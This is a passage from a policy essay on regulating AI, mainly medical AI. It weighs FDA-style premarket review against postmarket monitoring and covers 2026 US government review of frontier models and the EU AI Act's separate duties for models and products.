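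AI medical devices get a less demanding review than new drugs, though. Most reach the market by comparison with an older product, and very few have a registered trial that measures patients' health. A regulator that copied the FDA's process for AI devices would learn much less about benefits than one that copied its process for new drugs.

The institute acknowledges that FDA rules hinder competition and that industry fees pay for reviews, which gives companies influence over the agency. It also finds that the FDA's power is greatest before a product is sold and falls sharply afterward. That counts against proposals to review AI products lightly at first and rely on monitoring later.

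### When delay costs lives

The strongest objection to review before sale is that people can die while they wait for a useful product. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and blamed the law for most of the decline. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused. But review can also prevent harm. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few of them were American because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

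The right amount of caution depends on the patient's alternatives. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated in 2019 that the usual standard of proof for drugs was too strict for deadly diseases with no good treatment and too lenient for some milder ones.

The same reasoning applies to an insulin app that would prevent 10 deaths a month if it worked. Suppose review would take six months, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that the app has a dangerous fault that review would find. Waiting would then lead to 54 preventable deaths on average (10 a month for six months, multiplied by the 90% chance that the app is sound). If a faulty app would kill 300 people before anyone noticed, skipping review would cause 30 deaths on average, so releasing the app at once is better. If it would kill 1,000, the average rises to 100 deaths, and waiting is better.

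The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how quickly people notice a failure. Harm from advice that people follow at home is hard to detect, so monitoring is a poor substitute for early review of health chatbots unless companies set up ways to track what happens to their users.

The FDA's idea of relying more on monitoring has some precedent. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that existing FDA guidance already allows a similar shift toward monitoring for some devices, but the agency has been reluctant to make it.

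### Model-level review in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to review some models directly. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, directing agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

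The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing by order anyway, unless an existing law or a new one from Congress supported it.

The government soon used an existing power to stop a release. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. It argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

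On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. It said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's framework voluntary "in name only". According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models it covered. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

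These events are relevant to Carpenter and Ezell's conditions. The government knew which companies to contact, and the companies complied within days, so finding and controlling the leading American developers was easier than a skeptic might have expected. But the events did not show that anyone can measure the risks well, and outsiders cannot judge classified tests.

Stopping a model also affects every product that depends on it. A hospital using software built on Fable 5 could have lost that software for almost three weeks for reasons unrelated to patients. A model could also pass every cyberattack test and still produce instructions to inject ten times the right dose. The order covers what a model could help an attacker do and leaves medical advice to other rules.

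On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord focuses on how companies manage risk, so it is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers as companies than to an approval system for models.

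### Separate duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both models and products. The table gives the main dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 |
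| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |

The last date was originally August 2, 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it by a year.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This duty resembles the FDA's master file system, but disclosure is compulsory and the information goes to the company making the product. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

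The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need the government's approval before release.

The product rules cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They apply to AI in a medical device if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own safety laws.

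The two sets of rules can still leave a gap for a general chatbot. European device law also classifies a product by the purpose its maker gives it, so a chatbot without a medical purpose is not a medical device. Its developer has duties for the model, but nobody has to show that patients can use its advice safely.

### What evidence would favor each approach

Researchers could compare products that use the same model. If injury rates varied widely depending on the products' safeguards, that would favor review at the point of use. UpDoc's limit on dose changes, for example, works the same way whichever model handles the conversation. The case for reviewing the model would be stronger if the same mistakes appeared across products and stopped when the developer corrected the model. Testing either possibility would require incident reports that record the model and version each product was using.

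Deliberate misuse needs different evidence, because an attacker will not submit a product for review. The case for checking models before release would be much stronger if trials like the one with laboratory novices showed that newer models greatly increase what attackers can do. If most novices still failed at the physical work, that would support Ng's case for guarding laboratories and materials.

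Regulators can require both kinds of review, as the EU already does. But both need the same scarce experts, and each could become an excuse to neglect the other. A device maker might treat a master file as proof that its product is safe, or a model developer might leave all medical testing to device makers.

Regulators could sensibly divide review according to what each company knows. The developer knows how it trained the model, where the model has failed and when it will change. The device maker knows who will read "10 units" and what that person can check it against. With a consumer chatbot, one company usually knows both, so a regulator with the legal authority could ask it for both kinds of evidence.
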